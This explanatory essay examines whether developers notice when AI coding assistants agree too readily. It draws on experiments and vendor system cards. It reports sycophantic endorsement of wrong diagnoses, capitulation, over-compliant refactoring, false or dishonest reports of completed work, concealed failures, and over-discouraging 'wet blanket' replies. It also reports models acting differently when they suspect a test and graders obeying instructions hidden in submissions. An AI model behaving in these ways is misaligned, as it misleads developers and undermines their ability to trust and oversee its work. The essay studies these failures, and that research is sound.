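# Can developers detect when their coding assistant agrees with them too readily?

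## What agreeing too readily means and what it takes to detect it

AI coding assistants use large language models to answer questions about software and write code on request. Coding agents are assistants that also edit files and run commands themselves, over many steps. Developers use these tools to find bugs, weigh designs and check work, all of which depend on the assistant objecting when the developer is wrong. Language models are often poor at this. They show sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

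Suppose the checkout page of an online shop sometimes shows yesterday's price. The developer tells her assistant that two threads are racing to update the price record, and asks for a fix. The assistant agrees that this looks like a race condition (a fault where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first) and writes a lock so that only one thread can update the record at a time. The lock is good code, but the real fault is a stale cache. The page reads a saved copy of the price, and nothing clears that copy when the price changes. Since the fault comes and goes, the page may look right for the rest of the afternoon, and the developer closes the ticket.

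*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a paper on technical diagnosis, treats a user's unverified explanation as a possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for it. The developer had seen an old price and guessed that a race condition was responsible. An assistant that separated her observation from her guess would have checked where the page gets its price before writing anything.

### Four ways of agreeing too readily

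The lock is an example of unwarranted agreement, which means endorsing a claim or proposal that the available evidence does not support. This can be a diagnosis or a weak design, and the assistant can endorse it without saying so. If the assistant had written the lock without mentioning the cause, it would still have accepted the same false premise. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call this premise endorsement and count it among the subtler kinds of sycophancy.

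Models seem to defer more when users assign work than when they ask questions. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far the support a model expresses for a factual claim moves with the user's apparent belief. On their scale, 0 means no movement and 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief does. When users asked questions, current flagship models scored between roughly 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the range was 17 to 70, and Fable 5 rose to 19. The claims were general ones, not about code, but "add a lock to fix the race" also takes a diagnosis for granted. Botas and colleagues also point out that deference comes in degrees. If an assistant has good reason to doubt the race but replies that a lock "might well help", it has moved towards the user's diagnosis without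 endorsing it.

Capitulation is abandoning a correct answer because the user objected, without new evidence. Suppose the assistant had immediately identified the cache as the cause, the developer had replied that it was definitely threading, and the assistant had apologised and written the lock. The code would be the same, but she would already have seen the right answer. If she had pasted in a trace of two interleaved writes, it would have been reasonable for the assistant to change its answer. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between an objection alone and new evidence.

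Over-compliance means carrying out a request that does not improve the code instead of telling the developer that it won't help. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer asked coding agents ten times in a row to refactor small, clean programs (that is, to tidy their structure without changing what they do). The simulated developer never gave a target or a reason. Nearly all the gain in code quality came in the first round, but the agents kept editing. Sometimes an agent said no edit was needed and edited the code in the same turn, so a developer who read only the reply would have found nothing wrong.

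The remaining form is false confirmation, in which the assistant says that code works, a test passes or a task is finished when this is not so. It doesn't fit easily with the other forms, because the developer may have claimed nothing. Under the rule that Li and colleagues propose, an answer is sycophantic only if the user gave some cue, the answer shifted towards the cue, and the shift reduced its accuracy or scrutiny or left out a needed correction. A false "all tests pass" may be an ordinary mistake made without any cue. The difference hardly matters to the developer, who needs to know that the tests fail. Calling the answer sycophantic is a claim about why the model gave it, and she can usually check whether the evidence supports the answer without knowing that.

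Flattery is different from agreeing too readily. An assistant can call a question brilliant and then correct it, or endorse a wrong diagnosis without any praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found the same separation inside models. They studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers that showed it and answers that didn't. Adding or subtracting that difference while the model was writing raised or lowered the behaviour with little effect on the other two. A vendor could presumably remove an assistant's praise without reducing how often it endorses wrong claims.

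Flattery and agreement overlap when the praise is for the work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that excessive praise usually exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced. An assistant that calls a weak design elegant both flatters the developer and endorses the design.

### A contested definition

Researchers have not agreed on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and sorted the behaviours by what the answer accommodates and whether it does so openly or by implication. The table shows how many papers cover each kind; one paper can count in several cells.

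| What the answer accommodates | Openly | By implication |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Explicitly agreeing with a false diagnosis falls in the best-studied cell of the grid. Building on the diagnosis without comment falls in the adjacent cell, which has a quarter as many papers. Over-compliance and false confirmation don't clearly fit anywhere in the grid, since a needless refactoring goes along with a request more than a belief.

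Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.184, where 1 would be perfect, while the average over all 106 reached 0.960. The group's ranking is therefore stable, but one expert's ratings predict another's poorly. The experts rated capitulation the most sycophantic. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but deference conveyed by wording alone scored 0.21. When the model went along with the user's positions, by contrast, it made almost no difference whether it did so openly (1.13 on average) or by implication (1.20).

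SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, but ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. A vendor's announcement that a new model is "less sycophantic" therefore means little until one knows which behaviour the vendor measured. Developers are better placed than most users to detect sycophancy because somebody can check a diagnosis or a test result by looking up the answer or running the code, though designs are harder to check.

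### Why training rewards agreement

Of the surveyed experts, 88.7% named learning from human preferences as the primary cause of assistants agreeing too readily. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

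Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the training makes matters worse. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the training. For small β, the rate of endorsement changes by about

β · Cov(A, r),

with the covariance running over the answers that the model would have given beforehand. Agreement grows, in other words, if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. It also matters how unsure the model was to begin with, since a model that almost never endorses the false belief gives the training hardly anything to amplify.

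To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest. When they sampled several replies and kept the best-scoring one, agreement rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second.

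Studies of users help explain why raters would lean towards agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on interpersonal conflicts with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people discuss policy or improve an email with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure in 81.9% of benchmark questions, against 59.6% for the model without such instructions, but users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying.

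None of these people were judging code, and an engineer who has to reopen the ticket when a fix fails may prefer different answers. Training on code can also take its reward from unit tests, whose results don't depend on whether the answer pleases anyone. But tests don't check whether the diagnosis was right, and the lock from the checkout page would probably pass every test the shop had.

### When agreement is worth something

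A good assistant takes the developer's opinion into account. She knows the system and may have watched the failure happen, so when she says "race condition", the assistant should consider one somewhat more likely. It agrees too readily when it gives her opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much apparent approval-seeking is this kind of misweighting. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. Claims from an apparently credible outside source swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer, which a simple wish to please does not easily explain. The account from training could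 still be right, since habits learned from human ratings could persist when no human is looking. But the results suggest that how the developer phrases her theory matters. When a user reported a wrong answer as the result from a lookup tool, the report swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. So "The profiler shows a race" will probably sway the assistant more than "I think it's a race", even if the developer has misread the profiler.

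Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. That seems correct, since a model should give some weight to a careful trace even if it happens to mislead, but shouldn't instantly accept a hunch just because it happens to be true. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' belief changes with those that probability theory prescribes, found that when a model updated too little on the evidence, deferring to the user usually brought it closer to the right belief by accident.

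An invented example shows how much a developer can learn from her assistant's agreement. She brings it 40 proposals, of which 30 are sound and 10 flawed. The assistant endorses 28 of the sound ones and 8 of the flawed ones. Before she asks, the chance that a given proposal is sound is 30/40, or 75%. After an endorsement, it is 28/36, or about 78%, a gain of about three percentage points.

The assistant endorses 93% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones, and how informative an endorsement is depends only on the ratio between these rates. If they were equal, an endorsement would carry no information, however well argued. Had the assistant endorsed only 2 of the flawed proposals, its approval would have raised the chance that a proposal is sound to 28/30, or 93%. Its rare objections are more informative. It objects to four proposals, two of them flawed, so an objection raises the chance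 of a flaw from 25% to 50%. Counting correct verdicts hides all this, because the assistant is right 30 times out of 40, the same score as a program that approves everything.

Agreement can make a person more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and gets back examples drawn from that hypothesis instead of from the world. Even without any bias, she grows steadily more confident if she mistakes the examples for independent evidence. Averaged over many such people, however, belief in each hypothesis stays where it was before the conversation. A developer who asks how threads might race in her checkout code is in much the same position, because her question guarantees that she will get several plausible mechanisms.

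In a test of the idea, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was "all even". Of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. In the more direct comparison, 8.4% of people found the rule when the examples were chosen to confirm their guesses and 14.1% when the examples were chosen to contradict them, but this difference was too small for the study to establish.

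### Three levels of detection

"Noticing that the assistant agrees too much" can mean several things, and a developer can manage one of them without the others.

A developer may notice an agreeable manner, such as praise, exclamation marks and an apology after every objection, without knowing anything about the code. But manner is a weak sign of trouble because it is only loosely related to the assistant's verdict. Users' reactions to the manner don't help them judge the verdict either. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users dislike obsequiousness and like excitement, but see uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad in itself.

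She may instead notice that the agreement carries little information. She can't judge this from a single reply, because it depends on the assistant's habits. In the example, she sees the assistant approve 36 of 40 proposals, which would be fine if 36 had been sound. She can tell that the approvals were nearly automatic only by learning what happened to the flawed proposals.

Catching a particular wrong endorsement is different from both. She can know that 8 of the 36 approvals are wrong without knowing which 8. The reply's text may not help, because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues note, sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical even where the model's internal activity differs. The chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a debugging experiment with students, was instructed to affirm flawed beliefs without hinting at a better answer. She needs evidence from outside the conversation,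 such as a look at the cache. But an engineer who checks the cache out of habit will catch the error without having formed any opinion of the assistant.

A developer's ability to detect wrong approvals is the gap between two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong approvals that she challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct approvals that she challenges by mistake. Both are needed because a developer who distrusts everything challenges all 8 wrong approvals but also all 28 correct ones, so both her rates are 100%. One who tosses a coin can expect to challenge 4 of the wrong approvals and 14 of the correct ones, so both rates are 50%. In either case, 22% of the challenged approvals are wrong, the same share as among all 36, so these developers are no better than chance at picking out the wrong ones. A developer who challenges 6 of the wrong approvals and 7 of the correct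 ones has a lower hit rate than the one who distrusts everything, 75%, but her false-alarm rate is only 25%, and nearly half of the approvals she challenges are wrong.

Models, too, can look like good judges simply because they reject most suggestions, including correct ones. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct, so Opus must have rejected many correct ones.

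False alarms can do more than waste a developer's time, because pushing back can itself make the assistant give in. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, which found a sycophancy rate of 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Those figures do not show that pushback caused the difference, and they do not come from programming. Still, a developer who objects to a correct diagnosis just to be safe may talk the assistant out of it.

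## How often coding assistants agree when they should object

In the invented example of the 40 proposals, the assistant endorsed 8 of the 10 flawed ones. Real assistants have no single such rate, because it varies with the model, the wording of the request and the form of agreement measured. The most detailed measurements for code are of over-compliance, though vendors also publish some figures on false confirmation. For wrong diagnoses and weak designs, the cases most like the checkout page, most of the numbers come from questions outside programming.

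### Ten requests to refactor

Jiang and colleagues chose refactoring for their experiment because a request to tidy code has no natural end. Benchmarks for coding agents give credit for correct changes but never for leaving code alone, so they don't penalize an agent that can't stop editing. The experiment used 60 Java programs that left little to improve. Fifty were textbook algorithms, each in a single file of 13 to 229 lines. The other ten were highly graded student assignments of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines, spread over many files.

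Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on the programs, using five models between them. Another language model played the developer and gave no target or reason for its requests. Each agent had access to the whole conversation throughout the ten requests, and there were 3,000 turns in all.

A well-judged agent would decline at the first request, or make one useful pass and decline at the second. The agents left the code untouched in only 454 turns, or 15%. They were able to object, and explicitly declined in 378 of those turns, in one case with the words "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." In 275 they asked for a concrete goal, and in 214 they said the code was already good enough. A developer would easily notice replies like these, but would not have received one in most turns.

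Jiang and colleagues define six signals of over-compliance. The basic one is churn before stopping. If a program starts with l₀ lines, the agent adds, deletes or modifies Δlₜ lines at turn t, and t* is the first turn at which it changes nothing, then

churn before stopping = (Δl₁ + Δl₂ + … + Δlₜ*) / l₀.

A value of 8 means the agent changed eight times as many lines as the program originally had. If the agent never stops, t* is 10. The table gives averages for the 50 algorithm programs. The last column counts classes and methods the agent added and later deleted.

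| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn before stopping | Edits despite saying none are needed | Additions later deleted, per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 24.3% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 4.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 16.0% | 13.0 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 changed nearly the same amount of code before stopping, even though Opus stopped after about two rounds of edits and GPT-5.5 hardly stopped at all. Dividing the average amount of code changed by the average number of rounds gives a crude estimate that Opus changed about four times the size of the original program in each round, while GPT-5.5 changed about as much as the original program.

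The ratios were much lower on the student assignments, from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4, but the programs were far longer. Even a ratio of 0.47 means somebody has to review between 650 and 970 changed lines, while a ratio of eight on a 13-line program means only about 100.

A second signal measures edits after the first stop. Opus 4.8 did worst, with edits amounting to 6.7 times the original program, against 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is unfair because that model first stopped near the tenth turn and had almost no turns left to resume editing. But the number of turns left can't explain the gap between the two Claude models, since Opus had about seven and Sonnet about five, and Opus changed more than four times as much. So a developer who asks again after an agent reports that the code is finished may well get more edits.

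The rate at which models edit code despite saying that no edits are needed is harder to interpret. On the student assignments it reached 71.7% for Opus 4.8, more than twice the rate of any other model. But Jiang and colleagues found these statements with a keyword search. By their accuracy figures, the search flagged about 600 turns across the experiment, and the code changed in about 170 of them. They treated a match in a turn with edits as an error when they tuned the search, but as a contradiction when they computed the signal. Some of the 170 must be real contradictions, but in others the model may have said that one class was already clean while editing a different class.

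The 16% rate for GPT-5.4 is also odd. This model edited the algorithm programs on every turn before the tenth, so whenever it said in those turns that no edit was needed, it must have made one anyway. A rate of 16% is hard to explain unless the average counts runs without any such statement as zero. If it does, the GPT models' rates may be low mainly because these models seldom said the code was finished, and the signal should not be used to rank them against Claude.

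After the first round, further edits barely improved complexity or estimated technical debt (the work that poor code leaves for later), while coupling, the degree to which classes depend on one another, kept rising. On average, Opus 4.8 added 42 classes and methods to an algorithm program and deleted 7. GPT-5.5 split code out into new methods or classes about 23 times per student assignment and almost never merged any back. About a quarter of the GPT models' changes to the algorithm programs were in places they had already edited, compared with 4% for Opus. A developer who sees the same method change repeatedly has a hint that something is wrong, but edits in new places probably look more like progress.

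The agents arguably only did what the user asked. Somebody who requests a tenth refactoring presumably wants one, and an agent can reasonably comply as long as it mentions that the change adds little. So not every edit after the first round should count as a failure of judgement.

 The silence is the better evidence of over-compliance, since most of the edits came without any warning that they were no longer worth making.

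The experiment's totals are also limited evidence about ordinary work. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as a worst case, a "semi-adversarial" user who has no goal and never stops asking. They ran each program once per model, used only Java, and did not check that the programs still worked after ten rounds. No human developer took part in the sessions, so the experiment measures how much over-compliance there was to notice, but not how much of it a developer would have noticed.

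### Does better wording help?

An experienced engineer would rarely type "refactor further" ten times, so Jiang and colleagues also ran a variation that simulated an expert developer giving concrete directions, modelled on real prompts from developers with more than five years of experience. Churn before stopping rose, and the agents deleted more of their own additions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that novice phrasing does not explain over-compliance. That seems right, but the rise in churn is weaker evidence than it looks. A concrete direction gives the agent a reason to edit, so some of the additional churn may have been legitimate work. Whether the agent should have objected depends on whether the direction was good, which churn doesn't measure. Still, the result counts against the hope that agents will object more readily to people who write like professionals.

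More reasoning effort did not help either. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a binary-search program ten times at each of five effort levels. At higher levels, the agent undid and redid more of its own work. They also tried large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, where single turns changed thousands of lines. But projects of that size nearly always have something left to tidy, so it is harder to say which edits were unnecessary.

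Developers also control the tone of their requests. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) compared neutral requests with polite, sarcastic, rude and threatening ones, using Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Neutral requests scored highest for correctness, averaging 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised the sycophancy score by 82.5%. Politeness lowered correctness by 4.7% and raised sycophancy by 36.4%. Threats lowered correctness by only 1.5% but made the models 52.9% more defensive.

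A developer who dropped the sarcasm would cut the sycophancy score by about 45%, and one who dropped the politeness would cut it by about 27%. The gains in correctness are small, with sarcastic requests scoring about 5.35 and polite ones about 5.60. Since sycophancy changed much more than correctness, part of its increase may be in the tone of the replies rather than their verdicts. The percentages are also relative, so an increase of 82.5% could take a score from 1 to 1.8 or from 4 to 7.3, and neither change would show how many wrong proposals the model endorsed.

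Jagannathan and Mirchandani recommend professional, neutral prompts, which are easy to try. But a neutral tone does not remove a false premise. For example, "Add a lock to fix the race" is neutral in tone but still gives the assistant the wrong diagnosis.

### "You're absolutely right!"

Developers have noticed that their assistants agree with them a lot. In the summer of 2025, a bug report on version 1.0.51 of Claude Code described the model as far too sycophantic. Its main evidence, quoted in pr337h4m's *Bug Report*, was that Claude said "You're absolutely right!" or a close variant "on a sizeable fraction of responses". pr337h4m's post *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything* collected 773 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

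Those points are votes on a complaint about a phrase, and they don't show that anyone noticed the assistant agreeing wrongly. A developer who has just corrected the assistant's mistake may well be right, in which case the phrase is only annoying. It would help developers find errors only if it appeared more often when the assistant was wrong to agree than when it was right to.

The bug report proposed either making the model less sycophantic, through training or new instructions, or removing phrases such as "absolutely right". If the vendor had only removed the phrases, the assistant would have kept approving the same proposals, but a team that judged the new version by how often it used those phrases would have concluded that the problem was gone.

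### What vendors measure

Vendors test for some of this before releasing a model and publish results in a document called a system card. Their figures on code mostly concern a model's reports about its own work, so they are evidence about false confirmation.

In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledged that models sometimes confidently claim progress on thin evidence. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the announcement's finding that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. A fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%, and developers need to know the current rate to decide how carefully to check. The figure also covers only code the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the model became less willing to praise a developer's weak design.

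Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the system card for those models, does give absolute rates. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The older model's rate presumably comes from cases designed to tempt it to be dishonest, since few developers would keep using an assistant that misreported two-thirds of its work. The improvement is large, but at 4.6% a developer would still see a false summary in about one of every 22 such cases, which is rare enough for her to get out of the habit of checking.

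The trend has continued at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, such as a developer telling her coding agent that the database team has approved a change. The card also reports that the model more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

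New releases are not always better. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report from the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal failures in its coding work in OpenAI's tests. The figure is given without either rate or the name of the comparison model, so it is little help in estimating how often a developer would run into the problem. It is still a reason not to assume that the newest model needs the least checking.

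Vendors mostly measure sycophancy outside of coding. Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6 across its general tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 80.0% for honesty about false premises, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. That test is the closest to the checkout page case, but it is grouped with tests of factual knowledge, and a model that can identify a false historical claim may still be unable to distinguish a race condition from a stale cache.

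Sycophancy rates also vary too much between subjects for any one of them to be applied to programming. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic describes using an automatic classifier to analyze requests for personal guidance. The classifier assessed whether the assistant was willing to push back, hold a position under challenge, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate for programming might be well below 9%, because facts constrain the answer, or above it, because developers so often take a diagnosis for granted in their requests.

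Another difficulty with tests that vendors run themselves is that models can often tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. But in 36% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For the later Mythos 5.2 the share was 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports both figures, criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for hardly estimating how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If models object more when they suspect a test, developers will see more agreement in their work than the audits suggest. Jiang and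 colleagues ran into the same problem on a small scale. When their simulated developer sent only the word "refactor", some agents recognised a test environment.

### Vague requests and false premises

Some code benchmarks test whether a model notices a problem with the request, and Jiang and colleagues describe three that are closely related to this question. Ambig-SWE uses ambiguous versions of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real problems from GitHub. Agents often failed to recognise that they lacked information, and asking clarifying questions recovered much of the lost performance. In CodeTaste, models refactored better when told exactly what to change and struggled to identify the right refactoring when the request for improvement was vague. *The Compliance Paradox* tested models that grade student programs and found that those tuned for helpfulness may obey instructions hidden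 in a submission instead of judging the code.

An agent that fills in a gap without asking is not quite agreeing too readily, because the developer has not claimed anything false. But the habit that Ambig-SWE exposes would also cause harm in the checkout page example. The developer's report left out where the page gets its price, and a single question about that would have led to the cache. Unlike the ambiguous requests, hers seems complete because it names a cause and a remedy. Nothing in the wording prompts the agent to ask, and it has to doubt a specific statement by somebody who knows the system better than it does. Agents would probably do worse at this than at spotting missing information, especially since models in the study by Botas and colleagues deferred much more when a task took the claim for granted. But that study used general claims, and the size of the effect in code could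 be quite different.

### Objecting too much

Training a model to agree less can also make it object when it shouldn't. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. This finding concerns tone across all subjects, and a discouraging reply may be correct. Users have also had mixed reactions to franker models. When Opus 4.8 came out, Gizmodo reported some early criticism of its honesty, though this did not seem to be the majority view and other users praised the change.

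Overcorrection can make an assistant's objections less reliable. Suppose a new version of the assistant in the invented example objects to 9 of the 10 flawed proposals, but also to 12 of the 30 sound ones. Its approval has become very informative, since 18 of the 19 proposals it endorses are sound. But only 9 of its 21 objections point to a real flaw, which is 43%, down from 50%. A developer may start to override objections out of habit, including the nine that are correct.

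In the refactoring experiment, Jiang and colleagues would accept an agent that declined the first request, on the grounds that the programs were already clean. Yet the first round of edits sharply reduced complexity and technical debt. An agent that refused all ten requests would have missed this one worthwhile round of refactoring, but the scoring would not have counted that against it, because none of the six signals would have shown over-compliance.

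## Noticing unwarranted agreement during a conversation

When the assistant tells the developer that her checkout bug looks like a race condition, she has to judge the answer before trying a fix. She can use only the reply, her knowledge of the system, and what she remembers of the assistant's earlier answers. Only one controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people in this position notice when a chatbot agrees with them too much, and its participants were students. The evidence on professional developers comes from observing them at work and from surveys.

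### Two chatbots and 24 students

For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and asked them to debug two small models, one for identifying people with high incomes and one for identifying good wines. The researchers planted four errors in the code or data for each. In the income data, for example, low earners outnumbered high earners by ten to one, so the model could be right most of the time while missing most of the high earners. Like the stale cache, errors of this kind don't crash the program but make its results wrong.

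Each student debugged one model with a chatbot that validated misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of models and chatbots, and didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the code and rated their confidence in 12 statements about it. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with the chatbot's help. Afterward, they rated the statements again and filled in a survey about the chatbot.

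Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each student message went first to a separate model, which had a list of the planted errors and noted what the student seemed to believe and which of those beliefs were wrong. The chatbot received these notes along with the message, so both versions had the same information about the student's mistakes. The researchers found that GPT-4.1 tended to correct misconceptions once it had a list of them, so the correcting chatbot needed no extra instructions. They told the validating chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs even when these were flawed, to supply any method the student asked for, and never to contradict the student.

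To check that this worked, the researchers gave both chatbots 80 questions containing a misconception and had another model compare the replies. The validating chatbot was rated more validating in 90% of comparisons. The correcting chatbot was rated more accurate in 68%, and the validating one in 23%. On 80 open questions, such as what a particular setting controls, the chatbots did not differ significantly in validation or accuracy.

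The researchers scored the students' models by F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. They expressed each result as a share of the possible improvement:

(student's F1 − original F1) / (fully repaired F1 − original F1).

Students achieved an average of 49.29% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.78% with the validating chatbot. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and results with the validating chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made the model worse.

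Two of the researchers also coded what each student did. They counted it as overreliance when a student followed the chatbot's advice and made a conceptually wrong change. Overreliance took up 47.4% of the working time with the validating chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. The students put misconceptions into their questions and followed the advice about equally often with both chatbots, so the difference was in the advice they got.

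When the students used the correcting chatbot, their wrong beliefs moved towards the truth, but those beliefs showed no significant change when they used the validating one. Bo and colleagues describe this as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions. The quiz results are better evidence that the validating chatbot left misconceptions in place than that it strengthened them, though either effect would have hurt a student with ten minutes to fix a model.

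In the survey, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, felt more engaged with it, and thought the model had improved more. So they noticed some difference between the chatbots, although with eight questions, one of these three results could be due to chance.

At the end, an interviewer asked the 24 participants whether they could describe any differences between the chatbots. Seven gave an answer related to sycophancy: three mentioned agreeableness, two said that one chatbot reinforced their ideas, and two said that it offered no alternatives. Another five noticed something else, such as the depth of the explanations, the formatting or the tone. The remaining 12 noticed no difference.

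### Why students blamed their own questions

Many of the students thought the two conversations had gone differently but attributed the difference to their own prompts. P13 believed the session with the validating chatbot had gone worse because of irrelevant or uninformed questions. P10 thought the same chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked it an open question. Even P21, one of the seven who described the agreement, added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

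This explanation was reasonable given what the students saw. The task changed whenever the chatbot did, and their questions changed with the task, so no student saw both chatbots answer the same question. P10 was also partly right, because the chatbots differed little on open questions. The researchers had seen this in their pilot studies, so they encouraged the students to begin with their own hypotheses.

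The students overlooked that a good assistant would have corrected a badly framed question. P6 expected this, saying "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Someone who believes this takes the lack of an objection as approval. The work itself also distracted the students. P3 explained that when you are stuck in your own head, "you are following down the same path and don't notice".

A developer whose lock fails to fix the checkout page can likewise blame herself for describing the bug badly. If the lock seems to work, she has nothing to explain. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes a similar problem. One student in a focus group said that if you tell an AI to do something it will "just go", so you never see the problems with the design. The researchers call this "the absence of any occasion to notice". Another student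 had a database request that kept failing because a time was in the wrong format. The first agent kept giving reasons and implementing fixes that were all wrong. The repeated failures at least gave the student a reason to try a different agent, and the student found the cause only after switching.

### What the 71% means

Bo and colleagues report that 17 of their 24 participants (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. They say in their introduction that this majority detected no differences at all, but only 12 students said so. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 29% who did notice runs from about 15% to 49%. Deciding who had noticed also required judgement. Bo and colleagues count P23 among those who noticed only a difference in tone, but P23 also said that the correcting chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality", which describes the experiment fairly well.

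The bigger difficulty is that the interviewer asked students to compare two chatbots from memory, and nobody asked them to flag replies that wrongly agreed with them. The 29% therefore doesn't measure how often they would catch a particular wrong endorsement, as a developer has to. The study also has no false-alarm rate. Measuring one would have required some students to use the same chatbot twice, to see how many still described one session as more agreeable.

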